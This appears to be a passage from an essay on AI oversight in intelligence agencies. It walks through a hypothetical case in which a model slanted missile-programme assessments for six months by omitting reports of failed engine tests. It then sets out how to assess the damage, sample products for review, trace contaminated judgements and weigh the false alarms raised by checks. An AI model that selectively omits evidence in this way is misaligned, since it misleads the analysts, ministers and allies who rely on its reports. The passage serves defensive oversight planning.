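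**Planning a damage assessment** may be the remedy that carries over best, because an agency can record a model's work far more completely than an officer's. The planning has to start early. The team that assessed the Ames damage had to ask military readers, sometimes years later, which reports had been important to them.

Someone outside the affected office should lead the damage assessment. The FBI insisted on assessing the damage done by Earl Pitts, a spy in its own ranks, and the inspector general criticised it for this. With AI, neither the office that bought the model nor the company that built it should lead the assessment. Graves points out that even if a company patches its model, it cannot recall an intelligence estimate.

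### Six months of slanted reports

Suppose an agency discovers in July that an AI model has been slanting its work on a foreign missile programme since January. The model tended to leave out reports of technical trouble, so the programme looked more advanced than it was. Over those six months, the model contributed to 2,500 intelligence products, each of which would take an analyst two days to redo. All the figures here are invented.

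The agency should immediately stop using the model for this work and preserve the exact version, its instructions and the original reports. It should also warn readers before it knows which products are wrong. It can then use its records to divide up the work.

| What the model did | Products | What the agency redoes | Analyst-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected or summarised evidence for an estimate, a major decision or an ally | 120 | All of them | 240 |
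| Selected or summarised evidence for other products | 680 | A random 100 | 200 |
| Only edited the language | 1,700 | A random 20, looking for changed judgements | 40 |

Ten analysts could finish this in 48 working days, or just under ten weeks. Redoing all 2,500 products would take them 500 working days.

The analysts should work from the original reports without seeing the model's version. Loyal analysts often disagree, so the agency should have two analysts separately redo some of the same products to learn how much disagreement is normal. It should then look for differences that lean in one direction. It should also redo some products from the previous autumn, because January is only the suspected start of the problem.

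Suppose 18 of the 120 important judgements change. One was that the country would have a new missile within two years. The model had left out four reports of failed engine tests, and with those included, the analysts expect the missile to take five years. A minister approved a new radar because of the earlier judgement but will not sign the contract until next month. The agency should reopen this judgement first and tell the minister the same day.

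Another judgement was that the country had closed a test site. This can stand because satellite photographs that never passed through the model show the same thing. A judgement can be kept if the remaining evidence supports it without relying on the model's choices, even if the model was involved in making it.

A third judgement went to an ally, who repeated it in its own report. The agency then cited that report as independent support in an August product. That product falls outside the six months and the model had no part in it, but it is still contaminated. Investigators therefore have to trace each slanted judgement forward through everything that cites it.

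The random sample helps with the rest. If four of the 100 products contain serious distortions, the best guess for all 680 is about 27, but the number could be under ten or over 60. The agency might then redo every product on the subjects of those four. Even if the sample contained no serious distortions, up to about 20 of the 680 could still have them. Someone senior has to decide whether that is acceptable and should record why.

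### What the precautions cost

The first drawback of suspicion is that it makes the model less useful. If analysts reread everything the model has read, the agency gains almost nothing from using it. Checking a sample keeps most of the benefit, but an agency may abandon even modest checks in a crisis. The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs accepted that tighter controls would make the FBI less efficient. It also described how senior managers, essentially without consulting the security staff, removed access restrictions from the main case system because the restrictions were slowing the investigation of the September 2001 attacks. An agency preparing for a war would feel the same pressure to drop its checks on AI, just when a slanted assessment could do the most harm.

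Suspicion also produces false alarms. Suppose one product in 100 is slanted, and a check flags 90 per cent of the slanted products and 5 per cent of the sound ones. Among 10,000 products, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495, so about five alarms in six would be false. If the agency withdrew the model at every alarm, it would keep interrupting its work, usually over a sound product. If it ignored the alarms, its staff would soon reason like Aragoncillo's security officer. The sensible response to a single alarm is to read the original reports.

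Mistaken suspicion badly harmed Karlow, Kovich, Nosenko and, much later, Brian Kelley. Suspending a model doesn't ruin anyone's career, so an agency can reasonably act on weaker evidence than it would need against an officer. But it can do so only if its staff can still work without the model.

A second developer's model would help with that, because it could take over while investigators examined the first and would probably not share a fault that one company had introduced by accident. It would also cost more and add another company whose employees might tamper with the product. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement should count for less than an analyst's own reading of the original reports.
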